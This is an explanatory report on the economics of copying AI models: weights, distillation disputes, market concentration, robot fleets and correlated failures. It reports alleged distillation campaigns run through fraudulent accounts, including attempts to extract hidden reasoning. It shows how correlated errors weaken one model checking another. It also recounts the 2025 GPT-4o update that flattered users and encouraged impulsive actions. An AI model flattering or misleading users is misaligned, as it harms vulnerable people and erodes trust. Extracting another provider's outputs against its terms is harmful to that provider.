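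If copyright covers the weights, the owner can sue anyone who copies them outside the terms of the licence. If it doesn't, the licence is at most a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. A company that gets the file from a third party may not have agreed to it.

### Distillation, the second way to copy a model

Customers can see a model's outputs even if its weights are secret. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". Hinton compares this imitation to education, but an AI teacher can answer millions of questions.

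The original method, which Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, trains the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible output. These contain more information than the answer alone. If the teacher gives a picture a 70% chance of being a dog and a 25% chance of being a wolf, those numbers also indicate that dogs and wolves look alike. Customers of a hosted model usually see only finished text. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that most people now use "distillation" to mean training on such text, which is a form of synthetic data.

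Worked examples that include the reasoning are especially useful. Martens reports that DeepSeek used 800,000 of them to fine-tune its R1 model. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model. Buying that many examples from a hosted model would cost $60,000, assuming 5,000 tokens per example and a price of $15 per million tokens. In February 2025 another team fine-tuned a model on just 1,000 examples.

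Those low figures leave out the earlier training that gave the student model its general abilities. A developer still needs its own chips. Martens cites research by Busbridge and colleagues in which a teacher model too far ahead of its student produced a worse student.

The student is also a different model with its own weights, and it may be weaker than the teacher at some tasks or lack its safeguards. The teacher's provider can close a customer's account, but this does not affect a student the customer has already trained.

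Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is common and often lawful. Developers distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. When they distil someone else's model, the terms of use matter. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* gives the example of Thinking Machines, a US company that used text from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model. Sequoia says this was legal, but the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit equivalent use of their outputs.

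### The accusations of 2026

US developers say that Chinese competitors have broken those terms on a large scale. Anthropic's February post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) makes the most detailed public accusation, alleging that three Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic alleges |
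|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

In a memo to the US Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying American models, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest such campaign it knew of. Alibaba had not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

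The US government took up the complaints. An April White House memo accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the country's cybersecurity agency said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from US models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

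Later that month OpenAI accused people linked to Moonshot AI of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning. It counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 accounts (Downing, 2026, *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*).

In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges over Kimi K3 as lacking evidence and legal basis, and said that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, and observes that the ministry denies the distillation while calling the practice widespread. Another *Global Times* article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), reports that in September the ministry called distillation a neutral technique and threatened countermeasures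 if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

Outsiders can't easily check who is right. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff, but its post describes these records without reproducing them. Anthropic also uses the episode to argue for the chip export controls it already supported. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot AI. In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had trained Kimi K3 on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*.

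Even if the figures are correct, they are a poor measure of what the student models learned. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than 1% of the total Anthropic reports, and fewer than a fifth of the examples used for R1. But 16,000 well-chosen pieces of reasoning could be valuable, since one team got results from 1,000.

### How much distillation helps the followers

Anthropic says that these Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. Beren accepts that text from a leading model is a very efficient way to start training a student model to reason, but doubts that losing access would slow Chinese developers much. Some researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* also pointed to Kimi K3's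 own technical innovations.

Training the same model with and without the disputed outputs would be a good test, but only the accused companies could do it. The question may also become less important, because a developer that loses access to Claude or GPT can download an open-weight model instead. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that these models are now strong enough to serve as teachers.

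### Will a few companies dominate?

Vipra and Korinek give several reasons to expect concentration. Training the most advanced models is becoming more expensive, so fewer companies can afford it. The same model can write code, plan holidays and give health advice, so a developer can spread its costs over many markets. The leading companies also have chips and data that are hard to get, and customers may find it inconvenient to switch. In 2023, OpenAI's models accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, including sales through Microsoft.

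The two economists expected a two-tier market, in which a few rich companies would offer the best models and many others would compete fiercely with models nearly as good. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives some support for the upper tier. It credits OpenAI and Google, which had far more computing power than most rivals, with innovations such as modern language models and reasoning models.

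Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between the tiers will nevertheless shrink. They measure models by their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, and use the formula

*L* = 1070·*C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7,

where *C* is the number of operations used in training. However much training a model gets, its loss never falls below 1.7. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations the model is about 0.20 above this floor, and at 10<sup>25</sup> about 0.14, so ten times the training improves the score by 0.06. Going from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> improves it by only 0.03.

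In the main scenario, a leader increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year while a follower's budget stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The leader's advantage peaks after a little over three years and then declines, even though the leader keeps raising its spending. With an older estimate of how training affects loss, the peak comes after about ten years.

The argument is weaker for newer kinds of training. Gundlach and colleagues assume that models learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and they are unsure what happens when models learn by trial and error or from data the models generate themselves. Small differences in loss could also matter a lot in a direct contest, such as between traders. In their evidence from 2025, models in a fixed low price range had moved closer to the best models on one benchmark, but a comparison by model size was inconclusive.

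Prices since then fit the two-tier picture better than a lasting monopoly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new benchmark score falls fastest at first. A developer can therefore charge a premium for a new ability but has to recover its training costs quickly. Open-weight models add to this pressure, and Brockman himself called one of them, Kimi K3, "pretty good".

Usage figures from OpenRouter are consistent with this. Chen and Li report that four of the five most-used models there in the week to 6 September 2026 were Chinese. The most used, from Tencent, processed 14.7 trillion tokens that week. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already processing more than that every day in 2025, so OpenRouter's customers are a small part of the market. They also choose a model for each job and can switch easily, which probably makes them more sensitive to price than most users.

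The supply of chips may be more concentrated than that of models. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs in early 2024. Every new host of an open-weight model adds to demand for chips.

Competition authorities could also make it harder for large developers to recover their costs through bundling. Martens notes that if the European Union designated such a company as a gatekeeper under its Digital Markets Act, the company might have to open its bundled services to rivals. This could help smaller developers in the short run but hurt them later if they rely on the large models to train their own.

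Restricting open-weight models would weaken competition, because their price limits what hosted providers can charge for similar work. According to the Chinese ministry's July statement, nearly 200 US start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models.

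## One program in many robots and vehicles

A hosted language model can serve a thousand more people within seconds if its servers have spare capacity. A robotaxi company needs hundreds more cars to carry a thousand more passengers at the same time. Every car can run the same driving software, but somebody has to build, calibrate, test, clean and repair each one.

### How a model controls a machine

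Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It takes camera images, the positions of the robot's joints and an instruction such as "fold the shirt", and outputs commands for the motors. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about 5 billion parameters from the American company Physical Intelligence. The model calculates 50 commands at a time, enough for one second of movement on most of the company's robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25, and the model then calculates a new set from fresh images.

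At two bytes per parameter, π0.7's weights take up about 10 gigabytes. Sending them to another robot at AWS's rate of 2 cents per gigabyte would cost about 20 cents.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, puts a copy of its driving software in each car, because a car in traffic can't wait for a distant server to reply. Slower machines can rely on a server. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering hosted models that customers can fine-tune on their own data and use to control their robots over a network. Delays still matter, so Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to keep a robot moving smoothly even when commands arrive up to 240 milliseconds late. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a smaller Google DeepMind model that runs on the robot itself, for robots without a reliable connection.

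### What every machine needs

Identical copies of a program run on robots and vehicles that are never exactly alike. A camera may sit at a slightly different angle on one machine than on another, or a gearbox may be slightly stiffer. Calibration measures these differences so that the software can correct for them. To calibrate a camera, engineers typically place a pattern at a known position, compare where it appears in the image with where it should appear, and save the correction on that machine.

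Small calibration errors matter. If a car's camera points one degree away from the angle set in its software, an object 50 metres ahead will seem almost 90 centimetres out of place. The same error would put a robot arm reaching 70 centimetres off target by just over a centimetre, enough to miss the edge of a shirt. A workshop may have to repeat the calibration after a collision or when a part is replaced.

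| Step | How often |
|---|---|
| Train the general model | Once per version |
| Adapt it to a new type of robot | Once per type, and sometimes again for a new version |
| Test the safety of the design | For each combination of robot type and software version |
| Get permission to operate | Usually for each operator and place |
| Copy the weights | For each machine and version, at a cost of cents |
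| Build and inspect the machine | For each machine |
| Calibrate sensors and motors | For each machine, and again after some repairs |
| Charge, clean and repair | For each machine, as long as it runs |

Safety tests are repeated because a model that is safe in one robot body may be dangerous in another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) says the company measured collision rates and quality of movement on specific robots, mostly standing ones with two arms. The tests did not cover robots that move around, so a customer who mounts the same arms on wheels can't rely on the results. The company also recommends safety mechanisms designed for the particular hardware and separate controllers to prevent collisions.

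### Staged release

An operator could send a new version to all its machines at once, but it is safer to test it first in simulation, then on a few supervised machines, then on a small share of the fleet, before sending it to the rest. If the new version has a common fault, the operator will probably notice while few machines are running that version.

Small trials are likely to miss rare faults. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 hours of work. Ten robots working ten hours a day complete 3,000 hours in a month, so the chance of seeing the fault is only about 3%. A thousand robots on the same schedule complete 10,000 hours a day, so the fault would appear about once every ten days. Some faults will therefore appear only after the software is in wide use.

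One early-stage example is a trial at two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers for the production line. It used two Google DeepMind models, one to follow the overall task and another, Gemini Robotics 2.5, to move its arms and hands. The robot succeeded in 96% of attempts, according to the Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), but Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many attempts there were.

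Testing a robot over more attempts gives a much more precise estimate of its success rate. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to almost 100%. If it succeeded in 960 of 1,000, the range would be about 95% to 97%. Even then, it would fail about 40 times in every thousand attempts, and a factory would need someone to deal with the failures.

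### What a body costs

Some humanoid robots now cost about as much as a car. AgiBot, a company in Shanghai, took in close to 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026 and shipped 9,700 humanoids, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). That is about $31,000 per robot, which is only a rough guide to the price because the revenue may include services and other products. Smaller models can be cheaper. AgiBot's Chinese rival Unitree launched its G1 humanoid at $16,000 in 2024.

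A $31,000 body costs about 150,000 times as much as sending a 20-cent copy of π0.7.

Production is growing fast, but analysts disagree about how many humanoids manufacturers have shipped.

| Estimate | Humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (China) | over 30,000, from Chinese companies alone |

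The IDC estimate comes from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) and the others from ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The estimates may differ partly because they define humanoids differently. Unitree's total of about 18,000 by August, for example, excludes its wheeled robots (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). All the estimates show steep growth, and by IDC's count shipments were more than five times higher than a year earlier.

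By the end of September, the 2026 total had passed 38,000 humanoid robots, according to Counterpoint figures in Modern Robotics' *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). Sending a 10-gigabyte model to all of them would cost $7,600, while the robots themselves would cost about $1.2 billion at AgiBot's average revenue per robot.

### Why bodies get cheaper but never free

Manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. Workers waste fewer parts, engineers simplify the design, and larger orders bring lower prices from suppliers. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright described the pattern in 1936, and economists often write it as

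*C*(*n*) = *C*<sub>0</sub>·(*n*/*n*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*b*</sup>,

where *C*<sub>0</sub> is the cost of a unit when total output has reached *n*<sub>0</sub>, and *C*(*n*) is the cost when it has reached *n*. Each time total output doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. The exponent *b* sets that percentage, and a value of 0.234 gives 15%.

AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026. If the 20,000th cost $20,000 and each doubling of total production cuts the cost per robot by 15%, a robot would cost about $3,900 after ten doublings, when the company would have built about 20 million. For the cost to fall to 20 cents, the same as copying the software, it would have to build more than 10<sup>25</sup> robots. The formula would fail long before then, because every robot needs metal, motors and a battery.

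AgiBot told Global Times that a working prototype, a product fit for mass production, and a system for long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges".

Robots and vehicles also wear out. If a robotaxi costs $100,000 and lasts 300,000 miles, depreciation comes to about 33 cents a mile, before electricity, cleaning and repairs. The company has to spend that money again when it replaces the car, but it can reuse the software because model weights don't wear out.

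### What sets the pace of Waymo's growth

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. The company had reported just over 1,500 in May 2025, so it added about 150 a month over those 17 months. To meet its target, it would have to add more than 1,100 a month. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf) also mentions a reported interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would require another 4,000 vehicles in about ten weeks.

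Waymo could make the 16,000 extra copies of its software in under an hour using the doubling method described earlier, even if the model had a trillion parameters.

The cars are expensive, and Waymo plans to pay for some of them from $5 billion it borrowed. It doesn't publish the cost of a finished vehicle, but at an assumed $100,000 each, 16,000 would cost $1.6 billion. Stumpf points out that the company also has to fit computers and sensors to its vans and employ staff to help the cars remotely.

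Waymo's vehicles are spread unevenly across 13 metropolitan areas. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, gives Bloomberg's breakdown of the fleet on 1 September, when service began in the three newest, Tampa, San Diego and Denver.

| Area | Vehicles | Service area in square kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
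| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Denver | dozens | 155 |

The three largest fleets account for about two-thirds of the vehicles. A company usually starts in a new city with a few cars in a limited area, then adds cars and expands the area as it gains experience.

Expanding the service area can be much faster than building cars. In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles (about 650 square kilometres) across five places within a week, according to Lambert (2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). But the existing cars have more ground to cover, so passengers may wait longer unless the fleet grows too.

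Waymo also needs permission to operate. In California, one state agency decides whether its cars may drive without a person at the wheel, and another decides whether it may charge passengers. Airports can set their own conditions. The permit San Francisco's airport gave Waymo in September 2025 required it to start with trained specialists in the cars, then run driverless trips for employees, before offering paid trips to the public.

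Each car can carry only one group of passengers at a time. State data show that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo had more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, so each car averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger, because they have to reach the next customer or return to charge. In the earlier example, this would raise the cost of wear from 33 cents a mile to more than 60 cents for each mile with a passenger.

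### One model in different kinds of robot

Developers have to collect new training examples for each type of robot, usually by having people steer it by remote control. A single model that could control many types could save them a lot of this work. Several recent experiments have tested how well skills carry over from one type to another.

Physical Intelligence collected most of its examples of laundry folding on small, light robots with two arms. Ai and colleagues tested the company's π0.7 model on folding T-shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data included these arms doing other tasks, but never folding laundry. π0.7 succeeded in 80% of its attempts.

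For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators, who had spent an average of 375 hours steering robots, tried to fold shirts with the UR5e arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time. On average, they completed 90.9% of the task, slightly more than the model's 85.6%. These were the operators' first attempts, and they would probably improve with practice.

The model adapted the movements it had learned to a different robot. Operators of the small robots often tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it, but when π0.7 controlled the UR5e arms, it gripped the cloth from straight above, which suits their shape better. In another test, the small robot used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt in, while a single UR5e arm did the whole job.

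π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but only 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. All the robots in the study had the same general kind of gripper, with two parallel fingers.

Google DeepMind had seen similar transfer in 2025 with its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model. The company reported that tasks shown in the training data only on ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on the Apollo humanoid and a pair of Franka arms, and vice versa (Google DeepMind, 2025).

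A robot that is absent from the training data is a harder test. *LAP* (Zha, 2026) describes a model that learns to express movements in ordinary language, so that it can use what it already learned about words. On several such robots, it succeeded more than half the time on average, about twice as often as the best earlier models. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes another model that completed some tasks on robots it was not trained on, but with low success rates and less precise movements.

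Part of the difficulty is visual, because a model learns what its gripper looks like in the camera image and can perform worse with one that looks different. *Cloak* (2026) points out that the grippers in the LAP experiments all had two parallel fingers and the same colour, which made the test easier. Its method hides the gripper from the part of the model that processes images, so the model can't depend on the gripper's appearance.

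For most practical work, developers still collect some data on the new robot. Parada writes that Google DeepMind's On-Device 2 model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. The company tested this on two robots absent from the model's earlier training and compared the model with its previous version.

| Robot | Model | Success with the least data | Success with the most data |
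|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

The new version learned much faster, but after adaptation it still failed almost half the time on one robot and a quarter of the time on the other. The percentages are consistent with as few as 15 attempts per result on the SO101 and 45 on the Dexmate, so the true failure rates could be noticeably different. Google DeepMind also says the model is weak on unfamiliar tasks and on robots with many joints.

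Delicate work remains hard even on robots the developers know well. The larger Gemini Robotics 2 model unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but did worse at tying rubbish bags and sealing plastic ones, according to 财联社's *谷歌发布新一代机器人AI模型 剑指“灵巧性”难题* (2026), another Chinese news report. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said robots still move slowly and cautiously. Version 2.5, which followed in November, was 20% to 30% faster, and its success rate was 30% to 100% higher, depending on the task. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to 40% would count as 100%.

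### Learning from the whole fleet

Running a model leaves its weights unchanged, so most robots don't get better at a job just by doing it. In fleet learning, a developer trains a new version of the model on recordings from many machines and sends it to every machine, so one robot's mistake can help all the others improve.

Pooling recordings from many robots helps most with rare events. If an event happens once in 1,000 hours, a robot that works ten hours a day will meet it about every 100 days, while a fleet of a thousand such robots will meet it about ten times a day. Pooling also helps make up for robots' slow learning. Rao noted that people often adjust after one or two mistakes, while robots need far more experience.

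π0.7 learned partly from recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. When Ai and colleagues trained a version without these recordings, it completed fewer tasks per hour in tests of making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. There is some evidence from commercial use too. Physical Intelligence quotes a maker of robots that pack online orders, which saw considerable improvements at its customers' sites over three generations of the model. It gives no figures, and the improvements could also have come from other changes between the generations.

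More data doesn't always help, however. The researchers ranked recordings of people folding laundry with robots by quality and speed, and trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. They trained one set of models with labels for speed, quality and mistakes, and another without. The models with labels kept improving as the researchers added more recordings, even though the average quality of the recordings fell. Without labels, adding worse recordings could make the model worse, because the training data didn't distinguish good folding from bad.

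People had to provide many of those labels, so the labour cost of fleet learning grows with the amount of data. A thousand robots doing the same job may also improve the model less than a smaller number doing different jobs. When the researchers removed the most varied 20% of their robot data, the model became much worse at new tasks, while removing a random 20% did far less harm.

Robots in homes and factories film people and confidential work, so customers may refuse to share the recordings with the operator. Recordings from one type of robot may also be of limited use to another, for the same reasons that skills don't always carry over. A new version of the software may do worse at something the old one did well, so the operator has to repeat the tests and the staged release each time. Otherwise, the whole fleet may start making the same new mistake.

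## When every copy has the same fault

Suppose an operator runs one program in 4,000 robotaxis, about as many as Waymo had in October 2026, and each car breaks down in traffic on one day in a thousand. The fleet averages four breakdowns a day, as it would if every car ran different software. But because the cars share a program, many of them may break down at once. A city can cope with four stranded cars a day much more easily than with 4,000 on one day every few years.

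### How correlation changes the odds

The usual measure of this bunching is the variance of the number of failures, which is

*N*·*p*·(1 − *p*)·[1 + (*N* − 1)·*ρ*].

*N* is the number of copies, and *p* is the probability that any one copy fails on a given day. *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of failures is *N*·*p*, whatever the value of *ρ*.

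Each copy contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the whole fleet contributes *N*·*p*·(1 − *p*). Correlation adds *ρ*·*p*·(1 − *p*) for every ordered pair of copies. A fleet of 4,000 copies has 4,000 × 3,999 such pairs, or almost 16 million, so even a small correlation has a large effect on the total variance.

The table uses 4,000 copies and *p* = 0.001. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and is roughly how far a day's count typically falls from the average.

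| Correlation *ρ* | Average failures a day | Standard deviation | Whole fleet fails about once every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | practically never |
| 0.01 | 4 | 13 | 270 years |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 27 years |
| 1 | 4 | 126 | 2.7 years |

The last column assumes that all the correlation comes from one shared fault that stops every car on the same day. *ρ* is then roughly the share of each car's failures that the shared fault causes. If the shared fault causes one failure in ten, the standard deviation is 20 times as high as with independent failures.

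When failures are independent, more than ten cars break down on the same day only about once a year, so the operator can plan how many tow trucks it needs. At a correlation of 1, no car needs towing for years, and then the whole fleet does on the same day.

Buying more cars doesn't smooth out this daily variation. Dividing *N* by the expression in square brackets gives the number of independent copies whose failure rate would vary as much from day to day as the fleet's. For 4,000 copies with a correlation of 0.1, that number is about ten. It never rises above 1/*ρ*, however large the fleet grows.

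### Different models often make the same mistakes

Two copies of one model usually give the same answer to the same question, right or wrong. A company could try to avoid this by using models from several developers, but the models' mistakes are also correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Accurate models agree on most questions because they are right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

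| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, had more mistakes in common. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Some of the agreement may arise because certain wrong answers are nearly right, so any good model might choose them. Whatever the cause, shared mistakes are a problem for a company that relies on several models for safety.

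Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the calculation for independent copies to a panel of nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of these errors are debatable.

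Even an accurate *ρ* doesn't determine how often everything fails together. Suppose three models each fail half the time, and the failures of any two are independent. All three might still fail together a quarter of the time, or never, depending on when the third one fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A standard statistical method based on the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once. Still, an operator that estimates *ρ* from ordinary days may underestimate how much could fail together on the worst day.

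Correlated errors also weaken the common practice of having one model check another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models, one that accepts 10% of false claims and one that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure is 5%, ten times as high.

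In tests on 15 open-weight models, the error correlation was 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. But choosing a checker from another family barely changed how often both models accepted a false claim. The rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose slightly with another. The accuracy of the two models mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

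### Many employers, one algorithm

Economists and computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of identical plants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without such a disaster, and even if the shared algorithm is better than what each user had before.

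In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that its rival can also use. An example with made-up numbers shows how the better method can produce worse results. Suppose only one of three applicants is suitable.

| Place on the list of the suitable applicant | Each firm's recruiter | Shared algorithm |
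|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 65% |
| Second | 20% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 15% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and one of the firms gets the suitable applicant 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, the firm that hires first gets the suitable applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the other firm's recruiter chooses independently between the remaining two and is right 70% of the time. One of the firms therefore gets the suitable applicant 88% of the time, because the second recruiter can correct the first one's mistake.

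Each firm still has a reason to switch to the algorithm. Switching raises a firm's chance of hiring the suitable applicant from 44% to 47.5% if its rival uses a recruiter, and from 42.25% to 42.5% if its rival already uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance, down from the original 44%.

The loss in this example is small, and that may be typical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this general kind, and concludes that monoculture in such a market doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of monoculture.

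Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with 20 language models, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm uses the same model for the same job, they all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% get no interviews. Some of those applicants may be unsuitable.

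The results were less one-sided when the researchers let each firm hire only one person and each applicant accept only one job. When all firms shared a single model, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better, because those ranked highest had several offers to choose from. But the firms did worse than with any other way of choosing models. They did best when each used a recent model from a different company, even though the errors of these models were more correlated than those of randomly selected models.

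### GPT-4o becomes too agreeable

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* notes that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

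The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thinks several changes that had each looked useful alone combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People often like agreeable answers, so this reward probably weakened the influence of another reward that had limited flattery.

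Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and released it anyway. The flattery was common, unlike a fault that appears once in 100,000 hours, but a larger trial would probably not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases them.

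The same fault harmed some people more than others. Excessive praise for a poem matters little, but encouragement to act on an impulse could be dangerous for someone in a crisis. OpenAI has not said how many people the update harmed.

### Waymo's cars stall in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. If the software can't determine that it is safe to go, the car sends a request to a remote assistant and waits for an answer.

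For the first few hours this worked well. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Waymo (2026) later told California's Public Utilities Commission that requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m. The assistants fell behind, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of a junction, with other drivers swerving around them. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most areas the next day.

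Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't continue without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself; in the rest, people had to retrieve the car. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in heavy traffic unrelated to the dark traffic lights. It gave no figure for a normal Saturday, so the number of extra stops is unknown.

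*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a March 2026 public hearing, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters heading to two fires. It puts the number of stalled robotaxis at more than 1,500, but that seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

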